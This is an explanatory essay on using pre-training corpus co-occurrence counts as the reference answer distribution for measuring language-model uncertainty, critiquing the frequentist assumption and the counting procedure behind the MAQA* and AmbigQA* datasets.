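# Using pre-training corpus frequencies as the true answer distribution for language models

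## What is an answer distribution, and why does anyone need the true one?

An answer distribution is the set of probabilities, adding up to 1, that a language model or any other source of answers assigns to the possible answers to one question. Evaluators mostly ignore this distribution and mark the model's answer right or wrong, which works well when a question has one right answer. When a question has several, evaluators may also want to know whether the model divides its probability among them in the right proportions. To find out, they need a second distribution to compare with the model's, called the reference distribution, or p*.

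Questions do not come with a true answer distribution, p*, so researchers have to find one. One proposal is to count how often each answer occurs together with the subject of the question in a large body of text, of the kind that language models learn from, and turn the counts into proportions. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) did this for about 3,000 questions in *The Illusion of Certainty* and concluded that current methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty stop working when questions have several right answers. How much of their evidence holds up depends on whether the proportions found in text match p*.

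### From tokens to answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "Met" has probability 0.8 as the first token of the reply and "formin" has probability 0.9 as the next token, then "Metformin" has probability 0.72.

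These numbers come from pre-training, in which developers run the model over a very large collection of text, the pre-training corpus, and adjust its parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. Most developers then train it further to follow instructions, producing an instruction-tuned model. The corpora behind most models are not public, so anyone who wants to count things in them has to use a substitute. Tomov and colleagues use English Wikipedia, which is common in pre-training, and check it against two open collections: RedPajama-V1, a close copy of the corpus behind Meta's Llama models, and the Pile.

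One answer can be worded in many ways, so its probability can be spread over many strings of tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France that puts 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London". The separate strings make the model look uncertain, but the first two mean the same thing, so it puts 0.9 on Paris and 0.1 on London. A semantic class is a group of answers that differ in wording but mean the same thing, and an answer distribution is a distribution over semantic classes.

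Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so researchers sample. Tomov and colleagues draw 30 answers per question, sort them into classes, add up the probabilities within each class and rescale the totals to sum to 1. Following Kuhn and colleagues, they put two answers in the same class if each implies the other, given the question. They check this with a smaller model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another.

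The sorting is good but not perfect, and its mistakes change the distribution. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found the method 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% on a reading-comprehension set. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports less encouraging results, with two versions of the method scoring between 0.61 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement with a human's grouping, where 1 is perfect. Answers at different levels of detail are an obvious source of mistakes. For example, one trivia question asks where in England Judi Dench was born, and the recorded answer is Yorkshire. "York" implies "Yorkshire" but not the reverse, so a strict test that requires implication in both directions puts this correct and more precise answer in a separate class, where it counts as an error.

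### Two ways to have several answers

Tomov and colleagues introduce their subject with two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, so a good model should put all its probability on insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several plausible answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors, which they say are not equally likely.

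A question can also have several answers because the asker left something out. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. Adding the year removes the ambiguity. By contrast, *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) gives the example of what the renewable energy sources are, where the asker's intention is already clear. Rewording that question can't reduce the answers to one without changing what it asks.

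A formula from Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, makes it easier to see why the difference matters for p*. They write the probability of answer a to question q as a sum over the question's possible readings d:

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) · P(d | q)

In the snake question, each reading has one answer, so all the spread comes from the second factor, how likely an asker is to mean each film. If 70% of askers mean the old film, p* is 0.7 for Holloway and 0.3 for Johansson, and a survey of askers could in principle measure these probabilities. The renewable energy question has one reading, so the spread has to come from the first factor. Solar and tidal power are both correct answers, and it is much less obvious what fact about the world would make one more probable than the other.

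The line between the two kinds depends on how much detail the question can include. Tomov and colleagues count their diabetes example as ambiguity that no clarification can remove. This seems debatable, because a doctor who knew the patient's kidney function and other illnesses would have fewer plausible answers.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities do most of the work in comparing a model's distribution p with the reference p*. With y running over the semantic classes and ln the natural logarithm, they are:

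- Entropy: H(p*) = −Σ p*(y) ln p*(y)
- Cross-entropy: CE(p*, p) = −Σ p*(y) ln p(y)
- KL divergence: KL(p* || p) = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)]

Entropy measures spread. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when K answers are equally likely. In the Paris example it is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings. Cross-entropy is the average penalty a model pays if answers arrive in the proportions of p* and each one costs minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. KL divergence is the part of that penalty that a better model could have avoided. It is 0 only when p equals p*, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for some correct answer approaches 0. Splitting the logarithm in the third formula gives the identity that the rest of the subject leans on:

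CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* || p)

The question "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" has two answers, Elsa and Anna. From their Wikipedia counts, Tomov and colleagues get p* = (0.67, 0.33), which has an entropy of 0.63. If a model predicts (0.60, 0.40), its cross-entropy is −0.67 ln 0.60 − 0.33 ln 0.40 = 0.34 + 0.30 = 0.64, so its KL divergence is a negligible 0.01. An overconfident model that predicts (0.95, 0.05) has a cross-entropy of 0.03 + 0.99 = 1.02, almost all of it from Anna, and a KL divergence of 1.02 − 0.63 = 0.39.

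| Prediction (Elsa, Anna) | Entropy of the prediction | Cross-entropy | KL divergence, p* = (0.67, 0.33) | KL divergence if only Elsa were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

The last column shows why we need p*. The predictions are the same as before, but with a different reference, the good model becomes the bad one and vice versa. We can't tell which case applies from the predictions alone. More generally, Tomov and colleagues prove that for any prediction over K answers, the KL divergence is 0 under one reference and at least ln K under another.

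They also use the usual names for the two terms, calling H(p*) the aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread in the correct answers, and KL(p* || p) the epistemic uncertainty, which is the model's error about that spread. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the first as irreducible and the second as due to lack of knowledge. It repeats the example of a weather forecaster who may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% while being very unsure of that estimate because she has little data.

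In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several quantities that need not coincide, and often confuse a model's expectations with properties of the data. Their own scheme includes the identity above as a special case, in plainer terms, where a model's discrepancy from a reference is its expected score minus the dispersion of the reference. They add that the reference distribution may itself be imperfect. That warning matters here because an error in p* affects both terms, misstating how ambiguous the question is and attributing the difference to the model.

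*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) further divides the aleatoric term into the part a clarification would remove and the part that would remain. Its example is "Who won the race?", asked without saying which race. The removable part, called specification uncertainty, is the average KL divergence from p* to the distribution that holds once the reading is known. The remainder is the average entropy after clarification. With the 70/30 split assumed above, the snake question has an entropy of 0.61, all of it removable. The removable part is harder to estimate from a model. With two small Gemma models, the paper's estimate separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with a score of about 0.66, compared with 0.52 for the undivided uncertainty and 0.5 for chance.

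### Where p* comes free, and where it does not

Most tests of uncertainty measures have avoided the problem by using questions with one answer, usually from *TriviaQA*. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected its roughly 95,000 questions, each with a text string that defines the correct answer, from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The reference distribution needs no further data because it is 1 for that answer and 0 for everything else. Its entropy is 0, and the KL divergence reduces to −ln p(correct answer), which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute.

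Even this p* depends on the assumption that the question has only one answer. Cole and colleagues suspect that some TriviaQA questions are ambiguous.

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask a question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree, but this can fail when the question has several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example in which 18 of 20 sampled answers are correct. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model gives acetaminophen all 18 times, and the confidence estimate is 0.9. Asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it gives acetaminophen in some of the 18 and ibuprofen in the rest, and the estimate falls to 0.3 although the accuracy is the same. They found the same pattern in a benchmark of 12,000 questions. As the number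 of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its agreement-based confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9%.

Their benchmark lists the correct answers without weighting them, which is enough for their purpose of checking whether an answer is right. The weights in p* are for a stricter test of the model's probabilities. Somebody who just wants the name of a princess won't mind if a model says Elsa 95% of the time. That matters only if the probabilities themselves are supposed to be informative, for example by showing how commonly each drug is used as a treatment.

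Two existing datasets supplied questions for the stricter test. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) took 14,042 real Google queries from a dataset whose users had assumed that each question had one answer. Paid annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and, for each one, changed the question as little as possible so that only that answer fit. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several plausible answers. For example, the first *Harry Potter* film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so either date could answer the question of when it came out. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event (39%), followed by unclear properties (27%) and unclear people or things (23%). *ASQA* (2022), a later dataset built on *AmbigQA*, reports that at least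 one annotator found 7,207 questions ambiguous, with between 2 and 46 readings each.

Every answer in AmbigQA comes with a clarified question, so most of the dataset's ambiguity can be removed by clarifying the question. This conflicts with Tomov and colleagues' stated focus on ambiguity that cannot be resolved. The answer lists also have gaps. Annotators working separately reached an agreement of only 60.8 out of 100 on the answers, although a later validation step raised the quality. Tang and colleagues still found the annotations incomplete or noisy often enough that they curated a cleaner set of 100 questions by hand. When a list is turned into a distribution, p* assigns any missing answer a probability of 0, so a model that gives that answer appears to be wrong.

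Yang and colleagues designed MAQA to avoid removable ambiguity. Its 2,042 questions clearly call for more than one answer. Of these, 642 test world knowledge, and a typical one asks for the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Most of the 642 were reworked from the same Google queries using GPT-4-turbo and then checked by hand. The reworked questions have 4.5 answers on average, and 50 additional questions with very long lists average 33. Another 400 are mathematical problems. The remaining 1,000 present a batch of yes-or-no questions and ask which ones have the answer yes. A correct reply is therefore a list of letters, and nobody could look up in a corpus how common "d" is as an answer. MAQA's questions also ask for all the answers at once, whereas an answer distribution needs a question that asks for a single answer.

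Neither dataset records how probable each answer is. Min and colleagues define the answers they collect as "equally plausible". Taken literally, this would make every p* uniform, but they seem to use the phrase to decide which answers to include, not to assign probabilities. Tomov and colleagues kept questions and answers from both datasets and used text to add the missing probabilities, creating MAQA* and AmbigQA*.

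## What does the frequentist assumption claim?

Tomov and colleagues write in the first version of their paper (November 2025) that the probability of an outcome "should equal its relative frequency" in the training data. They call this a frequentist view, after the tradition in statistics that treats probabilities as frequencies. To apply it, they estimate how often the pre-training corpus states the fact behind each correct answer. If "Metformin is a medication for type 2 diabetes" occurs more often than the same sentence about sulfonylureas, metformin gets the higher probability in p*.

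In their January 2026 revision, Tomov and colleagues state the assumption more weakly, claiming only that the probability correlates with the frequency. They still divide each answer's count by the total and use the result as an approximation of p*.

In the form the datasets rely on, the frequentist assumption is that an answer's relative frequency in the corpus approximates its true conditional probability given the question. Scoring models requires this, because a correlation between the two or a correct ranking of the answers is not enough. In the *Frozen* example, Elsa has 188 passages and Anna has 91. If these counts establish only that Elsa is the more probable answer, p* could be (0.51, 0.49), which favours the model that predicts (0.60, 0.40), or (0.99, 0.01), which favours the one that predicts (0.95, 0.05).

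To support the assumption, Tomov and colleagues cite evidence that models do better on facts that occur often in text, and that models' output probabilities correlate with co-occurrence counts. They also argue theoretically that an ideal model will reproduce the distribution of its training data as the amount of data grows without limit. Its epistemic uncertainty will then vanish, so any remaining uncertainty must be aleatoric.

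### Why an ideal learner copies its training data

The argument starts from a standard fact about the loss that developers minimise in pre-training. Take a context x, which can be any stretch of text, and let p_train(y | x) be the share of its occurrences that continue with y. A model that predicts q(y | x) has an average loss of

L(q) = −Σ p_train(y | x) ln q(y | x)

This is a cross-entropy with p_train in the place of p*, so it splits in the same way as before:

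L(q) = H(p_train) + KL(p_train || q)

The entropy depends only on the data, so the model can reduce only the KL divergence. That term is never negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t,

−KL(p_train || q) = Σ p_train ln(q / p_train) ≤ Σ p_train (q / p_train − 1) = Σ q − Σ p_train ≤ 0

The two sides are equal only if q matches p_train for every continuation, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data.

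For example, suppose a context occurs ten times and continues with "Elsa" seven times and "Anna" three times. A model that gives Elsa a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. At 0.6 the loss is 0.63, at 0.9 it is 0.76, and a model that is certain of Elsa has an infinite loss. Pre-training averages this loss over all the contexts in the corpus, so a model that could set its prediction for each context separately would minimize the loss by matching the corpus frequencies in every context. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls such a model an ideal estimator.

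This derivation locates the minimum but doesn't show that a learner reaches it. For that step Tomov and colleagues cite *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, whose general message is close to the opposite. It argues that even in the limit of infinite data, a model's predictions need not match the distribution behind its training data, because they also depend on the assumptions and design decisions that went into the model. The paper does include experiments in which a model is sure to recover the process that generated its data, given infinitely many examples, but it describes these set-ups as extremely simple. Tomov and colleagues address part of the dependence on model design in a footnote, where they assume that the model class is expressive enough to represent p*.

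Perhaps this doesn't matter much, since a reference distribution can be a useful standard even if no real model reaches it. The more serious problem is that the distribution that minimizes the training loss differs from the one calculated by counting answers in the corpus.

### Text that follows a question, and passages that share two terms

After a given question, a model minimizes its loss by predicting the distribution of text that follows that question in the corpus. A co-occurrence count instead measures how many passages contain both the question's keyword and an answer, in any order and with any text between them.

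Early language models used counts too, but of a different kind. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (1994) describes the classic estimate, which divides the number of times a word w follows a context c by the number of times the context occurs:

P(w | c) = N(c followed by w) / N(c)

The estimate of p* for a question x with keyword k has a similar form, but n(k, y) counts shared passages:

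p*(y | x) = n(k, y) / Σ n(k, y′)

Co-occurrence counts and next-token probabilities can differ greatly on the same text. One question in MAQA* asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, a teaching diagram of the three things a fire needs: heat, fuel and oxygen. Suppose a corpus has 100 passages on the subject, and all of them read "The fire triangle consists of heat, fuel and oxygen." Each answer appears with the keyword in 100 passages, so p* is one third for each. But a model that has reached the minimum loss on this corpus gives "heat" a probability of 1 after "The fire triangle consists of", because "heat" always comes next.

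The question itself never occurs in the imagined corpus, so no term in the loss depends on the model's answer to it, and the derivation allows any answer. Real corpora are far more varied, but they have the same problem. Tomov and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, reword every question to request exactly one answer, and they put four worked examples before each question when they test a base model. The resulting prompt is very unlikely to appear in any corpus. The model's answer depends on how it generalises from other text, which the derivation doesn't cover.

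Instruction-tuned models are also trained on a different objective. Wagner and Abend explain that tuning with rewards scores individual answers, so a model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on the best one, limited only by a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model. Tomov and colleagues find that the entropy of instruction-tuned models is close to zero on most questions, and they regard this as a failure to represent the answer distribution. Wagner and Abend argue that a model asked for an answer is making a prediction, so it is rational to concentrate probability on the best guess. In their view, researchers who call this poor calibration are comparing two distributions that were not meant to match.

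A defender of the counts could reply that exact strings don't matter, because models generalise across wordings, and a fact stated in many passages should influence the answer more than one stated in few. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) build a formal model along these lines in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They divide co-occurrence counts by their total and explicitly use the resulting frequencies as proxies for pre-training probabilities. Under their assumptions, the ratio between a model's probabilities for two candidate answers depends on the ratio between these frequencies.

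One assumption is that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the candidates. Hu and colleagues expect this to hold when the candidates rarely appear together in the training text and to fail when they often do. Almost any description of the fire triangle mentions heat, fuel and oxygen together, so if they are right, there is no particular reason to expect the probabilities of these three answers to follow the counts.

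Hu and colleagues could not measure the frequencies in their model, because the training corpora of the systems they tested are not public. They tested a cruder version of the idea with 2,925 questions in which a language model had to choose between two similar scientists. Models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, as judged by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. They would have made more if they simply tended to choose famous names. For GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the association between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution, misleads models. This is consistent with counting facts instead of names, but it is not evidence that probabilities are proportional to the counts.

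So the defender's reply is a hypothesis about how neural networks generalise. It may be true, and experiments can test it, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of cross-entropy. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they know of no empirical work showing that language models approach the co-occurrence distribution as data grow without limit.

Another, smaller mismatch would remain even if models did learn in proportion to the counts. Annotators decided which answers are correct, and p* gives all others a probability of 0, but corpora contain false answers too. If a fifth of the answers in the training text are false, an ideal learner will put only 0.8 on the correct ones. Even if it divides that 0.8 among them in the same proportions as p*, its KL divergence will be −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Contrary to the argument, its epistemic uncertainty would not vanish, because p* combines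 a human judgement of what is true with a measurement of what people write.

### Three meanings of "true distribution"

Much of the trouble comes from the word "true", which can refer to at least three distributions:

- **Written frequency:** how often text asserts each answer.
- **The learner's distribution:** how an ideal learner of that text would divide its probability among the answers when asked the question.
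- **The worldly rate:** how often each answer holds in the world.

Wagner and Abend make a similar distinction with a biased coin. Say that it lands heads 60% of the time, but people are more inclined to write about heads, so that 75% of written reports say "heads". A model that continues such reports should say "heads" with a probability of 0.75. A model that has to predict the next toss, and wants to be right as often as possible, should say "heads" every time. Someone who wants to know how the coin behaves needs the 60%. (The percentages are invented, but Wagner and Abend do mention evidence that language models favour heads even when told that the coin is fair.)

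The frequency of an outcome in text equals its real-world rate if writers see every outcome and always report it faithfully. If writers have to guess, the two match only if their beliefs match the true probabilities and they choose their guesses at random in those proportions. That would be strange, because a person who believes that heads has a 60% chance and wants to be right will always guess heads. Even writers who see the outcome may leave out what seems obvious, which is a form of reporting bias.

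For some questions, there is no real-world rate to match. In the Wikipedia passages that Tomov and colleagues counted, 31 support heat as a component of the fire triangle, 32 support fuel and 25 support oxygen, which gives p* = (0.35, 0.36, 0.29). But all three are always components, so the 36% for fuel doesn't correspond to any fact about fires, and better data about fires could not correct it. Equal shares would be a convention rather than a measurement, though they might look more neutral. Similarly, the answer list for the *Frozen* question treats Elsa and Anna as equally correct, and the 0.67 for Elsa reflects how often people write about her.

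Other questions do have some kind of rate. For the snake question, it is the share of people asking who mean each film. For the diabetes question, it could be the share of patients who take each drug, although a patient who asks which medication to take presumably wants a recommendation rather than a statistic.

Without a real-world rate for the answers, it is hard to see why a large KL divergence should count as ignorance. Suppose one model names oxygen 80% of the time and heat and fuel 10% each, all correct answers. Another names heat and fuel 30% of the time each, oxygen 20%, and carbon, which is wrong, the remaining 20%. With the Wikipedia p*, the KL divergence is 0.62 for the first model and 0.23 for the second, so the model that makes mistakes scores better. A p* with equal shares gives the same ranking, with 0.51 and 0.24, so the ranking does not depend on the Wikipedia counts. It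 comes from scoring a request for any one component as if it were a request for all three in fixed proportions.

Tomov and colleagues seem to mean the learner's distribution when they argue about the ideal model and when they call training statistics more principled than outside annotations, which may diverge from the training data. If p* is the learner's distribution, it doesn't matter that text misrepresents the world, because the model is supposed to match the text. But they also describe aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the distribution of true answers, and they motivate their work with medical diagnosis and legal advice. This suggests that p* should describe the world, since knowing how often Wikipedia mentions each drug does little to help a model advise a patient.

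The meaning of p* has shifted in later work. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) train separate parts of a model to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty, and use MAQA* as one of their benchmarks. They define p* as the distribution that infinitely many competent annotators would produce, and credit this definition to Tomov and colleagues. In their example, three of five annotators label an item as positive and two as unknown, which gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The weights in MAQA* don't come from annotators, but a plot of their MAQA* results uses the term "annotator entropy".

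The substitution matters because competent annotators would all know the three parts of the fire triangle, so their choices would show which part comes to mind first. There is no reason to expect this to match the frequencies in Wikipedia. Wagner and Abend object to the annotator definition more generally, because the share of people who choose an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct.

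Hu and colleagues distinguish these meanings. They use frequencies to describe what a model has learned, but compare the model with a separate ideal distribution and treat frequency as a source of error. Their example is a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Hu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the many texts that associate short distances with walking. Under the frequentist assumption, however, following the frequencies could not be a mistake. The two positions are compatible, because p* covers only correct answers, but that restriction comes from the annotators, not the frequencies.

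### Which corpus, and which keyword?

Philosophers have long argued about whether probabilities can be frequencies, and two of their objections apply to the counts. Finite frequentism holds that a probability is just the relative frequency in some actual, finite collection of cases. Critics such as Alan Hájek point out that a coin tossed only once would then have a probability of heads of exactly 0 or 1. Similarly, a correct answer that never shares a passage with the keyword in the corpus would have a probability of 0. Tomov and colleagues avoid this by discarding every question that has such an answer.

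A strict finite frequentist would also have to say that fuel is more probable than oxygen in the fire triangle example, because its count is 32 and oxygen's is 25. If the counts are instead a sample of what people tend to write, they are weak evidence of any difference. Three equally common answers would produce counts at least this uneven about 61% of the time, assuming the passages are independent. Tomov and colleagues seem to lean towards this second view, since one of their robustness checks treats p* as unknown and the counts as noisy evidence about it. But then p* is not the corpus frequency, and they still need to explain what it is.

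The other objection is the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many collections, and the frequency can differ between them. For a 60-year-old smoker who runs, the survival rates of 60-year-olds, smokers and runners may all be different, and it isn't obvious which is that person's probability of surviving. Similarly, Wikipedia, medical journals and patient forums probably mention diabetes drugs in different proportions.

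The keyword creates the same problem on a smaller scale. For the *Frozen* question, it could be the film's title or a phrase that includes "princess". Elsa becomes queen in the film, so a search for "princess" might well find relatively more passages about Anna. Tomov and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini choose the keywords. They then used another model to remove passages that don't state the fact, but this can't recover passages the keyword missed.

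If p* is the learner's distribution, the model's training text is at least a principled choice of corpus. But models from different developers have different training corpora, so each would need its own p*, and Tomov and colleagues score Llama, Gemma and Qwen models against the same one. No choice of keyword is principled, because models learn from whole contexts.

### The assumptions behind the proxy

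The frequentist assumption is really several assumptions, and which of them matter depends on what p* is supposed to mean.

| Assumption | Example of how it could fail | Which meaning of p* needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus is representative | Wikipedia covers a drug less than the model's training text does | All three |
| The counts capture the fact | A passage mentions Steve Jobs and Apple but not who founded the company | All three |
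| The answer list is complete | The annotators left out a correct drug, so its probability is 0 | All three |
| Models learn in proportion to the counts | Twice as many passages make an answer four times as probable | The learner's distribution |
| Text tracks the world | Writers mention unusual cases more than ordinary ones | The worldly rate |

Inferring equality from correlation requires the unstated assumption that learning is proportional. If an ideal learner's odds instead followed the square of the ratio between the counts, Elsa would get a probability of 0.81 rather than 0.67. If the odds followed the square root, she would get 0.59. All three rules put the answers in the same order, so even a perfect rank correlation between counts and probabilities would be consistent with any of them.

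If p* is the worldly rate, proportional learning need not be assumed, because the test is meant to find out whether the model gets the proportions right. The test then depends mainly on the assumption that frequencies in text reflect rates in the world, which comparing corpora can do little to check. Tomov and colleagues take the close agreement between Wikipedia, RedPajama-V1 and the Pile as validation of their p*. This agreement is good evidence that the choice among these three collections makes little difference on average. But if writers everywhere prefer the same drug or the same princess as a subject, the counts will agree across corpora and still be wrong about the world.

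## How are corpus counts turned into a distribution?

Tomov and colleagues get their counts from English Wikipedia in several steps, and almost every one of them can change the proportions.

### Finding the passages

First, GPT-4.1-mini rewords the questions so that each calls for a single answer. This changes MAQA's questions more than AmbigQA's, since Yang and colleagues note that most of AmbigQA's already do. The rewording matters more for the models under test than for p*, because the counts depend only on the keyword, the answers and the fact a passage must state.

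GPT-4.1-mini picks the keyword from the question and its answers, with instructions to use the fewest terms that reliably locate the fact. In one worked example in the prompt, the question is who wrote the song "Tell Your Heart to Beat Again", and the main keyword is the title. In another, the question is the legal age of marriage in the United States, and the main keyword is just "marriage", with "legal age" and "United States" as additional terms. Tomov and colleagues describe the search as using a single keyword. If so, the answer 18 would match any paragraph that contains "marriage" and the number 18, and a later step would have to remove nearly all of them.

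The search compares word stems, so "component" also finds "components", but stemming doesn't connect different names for the same thing. For example, one of the answers is C. Rajagopalachari, an Indian statesman also known as Rajaji, and a passage that only uses "Rajaji" would not match.

Tomov and colleagues divide Wikipedia into paragraphs and lists, which average about 65 words, and split the few very long ones further. This gives 65,069,586 passages. They assume that any relevant fact fits in a single paragraph or list. In their examples, each passage includes the titles of its article and section, which helps when a paragraph about a film never repeats the film's name. But titles also cause accidental matches. For example, a search for Barbara Stanwyck together with the television series *The Big Valley* finds a paragraph about how her co-star Peter Breck learned of her death, which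 matches only because its section title is "After The Big Valley".

### Checking that they state the fact

The next step removes accidental matches, which are passages that mention both the subject and the answer but don't support the fact. Tomov and colleagues give the example of the question "Who founded Apple?", to which Steve Jobs is a correct answer. A search for "Apple" and "Steve Jobs" finds passages that say he founded the company, but also passages that only describe him as its CEO. They therefore show each passage and the fact to another language model, Gemma 3 12B Instruct, ask whether the fact follows from the text, and count only the passages that get a "yes".

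Their published examples suggest that the check is useful but lenient. It rejects the paragraph about Breck. For a question about where the New Orleans Saints played after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it rejects a report of a 2001 game at the Alamodome in San Antonio but accepts a passage whose printed part mentions only negotiations to play there after the hurricane. It also accepts a passage about the comedy *Airplane!*, in which a character jokes about Stanwyck and then shouts some names from *The Big Valley*. Someone who knows the series could infer that Stanwyck was in the cast, but the printed part doesn't state it. The description of the procedure gives no error rate for the check.

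An overall error rate would not be enough anyway, because mistakes matter only when they affect rival answers differently. Let N be the number of passages that really state the fact for an answer, n the number that the procedure counts, and r = n/N. For two answers,

n₁ / n₂ = (N₁ / N₂) × (r₁ / r₂)

If the procedure misses 30% of the passages for every answer, the r's cancel and p* does not change. But if it finds 90% of the passages about Elsa and only 70% of those about Anna, the 188 and 91 passages it found correspond to actual totals of about 209 and 130. Elsa's share should then be 0.62 rather than 0.67.

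The cap on retrieved passages is a more predictable source of unequal errors. Tomov and colleagues retrieve at most 1,000 passages per answer to limit the amount of checking. If 5,000 passages mention the keyword with one answer and 1,000 mention it with another, 1,000 are checked for each. If the same fraction passes for both answers, p* becomes (0.50, 0.50) instead of (0.83, 0.17). A model that had learned the 5-to-1 ratio perfectly would then have a KL divergence of 0.29.

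The cap can even reverse the order of two answers, because it comes before the check. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 passages for the first answer state the fact, and 800 of the 1,000 for the second do. The correct counts are 1,000 and 800, but with the cap the expected counts are 200 and 800, so the less common answer gets four fifths of the probability. Checking a random 1,000 of the 5,000 passages and multiplying the share that passes by 5,000 would easily avoid this.

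Tomov and colleagues observe that answers rarely exceed the cap. The average counts, 115 in MAQA* and 56 in AmbigQA*, are consistent with that, although they include only passages that passed the check. The cap probably matters for a few questions with very common keywords.

### Zero counts and missing answers

Before dividing the counts by the total, Tomov and colleagues discard every question that has an answer with a count of zero. MAQA has 642 questions about world knowledge, and MAQA* has 468. Zero counts probably explain a large part of this difference, but not all of it.

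This rule favours questions with few answers. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of a zero count, the rule would keep 90% of questions with two answers but only 60% of those with ten. It also favours questions whose answers are about equally common. Suppose a question has 50 relevant passages and one of its answers has a true share of 2%. The chance that none of the passages mentions that answer is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the rule would drop more than a third of such questions. The datasets therefore contain too few questions with rare but correct answers, where we would most like to know whether a model gets the proportions right.

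The rule is not mathematically necessary, because KL(p* || p) stays finite when p* gives an answer a probability of 0. The only problem is that a correct answer should not have a probability of 0, and adding one to every count would solve that. For example, counts of 50 and 0 would become 51 and 1, giving p* = (0.98, 0.02).

An answer that the annotators forgot is harder to deal with, because its occurrences are never counted. Dividing the counts by their total then assigns its probability to the answers on the list. If the annotators had left oxygen out of the fire triangle, the remaining counts of 31 and 32 would give heat 0.49 and fuel 0.51. A model that gives each of the three components one third would have a KL divergence of 0.41, compared with 0.006 when the list is complete. A larger corpus would reduce the sampling noise in the counts but would not correct this error.

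### How much the counts could vary by chance

Many of the counts are small, so the shares computed from them would be imprecise even if every step worked perfectly. If we treat the passages as independent draws from what people write, a share p based on n passages has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the fire triangle, n is 88, and the 95% ranges are roughly 0.25 to 0.45 for heat, 0.26 to 0.46 for fuel and 0.19 to 0.38 for oxygen. These counts are too close to establish whether heat or fuel is more common. With no prior preference between them, 31 passages for heat and 32 for fuel make it only 55% likely that people write about fuel more often, and two more passages about heat would reverse the order.

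The *Frozen* counts give a much more precise estimate. With 279 passages, Elsa's share of 0.67 has a standard error of 0.028, giving a range of about 0.62 to 0.73. Her lead over Anna is very unlikely to be due to chance. Anywhere in this range, the earlier prediction of (0.60, 0.40) is better than the overconfident (0.95, 0.05). As Elsa's true share rises from 0.62 to 0.73, the first prediction's KL divergence stays between 0.00 and 0.04, while the second's falls from 0.51 to 0.26.

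But Wikipedia passages are not independent draws. Many come from the same article, and an editor who writes about Elsa in one paragraph is likely to mention her in the next. Editors also copy text between articles, so a film's plot may reappear in the articles on its sequel and soundtrack. Statisticians correct for this clustering by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passages per cluster and ρ is the correlation between passages in the same cluster. If the *Frozen* passages came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 2.5. The 279 passages would carry as much information as about 112 independent ones, and the range for Elsa would widen to 0.59–0.76.

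A single passage can also count for several answers. One published example praises Austria's Wachau Valley for its apricots and grapes, so it supports two answers to the question of what the valley produces. This overlap can make a difference between answers more certain. In the fire triangle example, the totals are 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. If 24 of the passages named all three, the remaining counts would be 7, 8 and 1. Those would be stronger evidence than the totals that writers mention oxygen less often, though they still wouldn't show whether writers mention heat or fuel more often.

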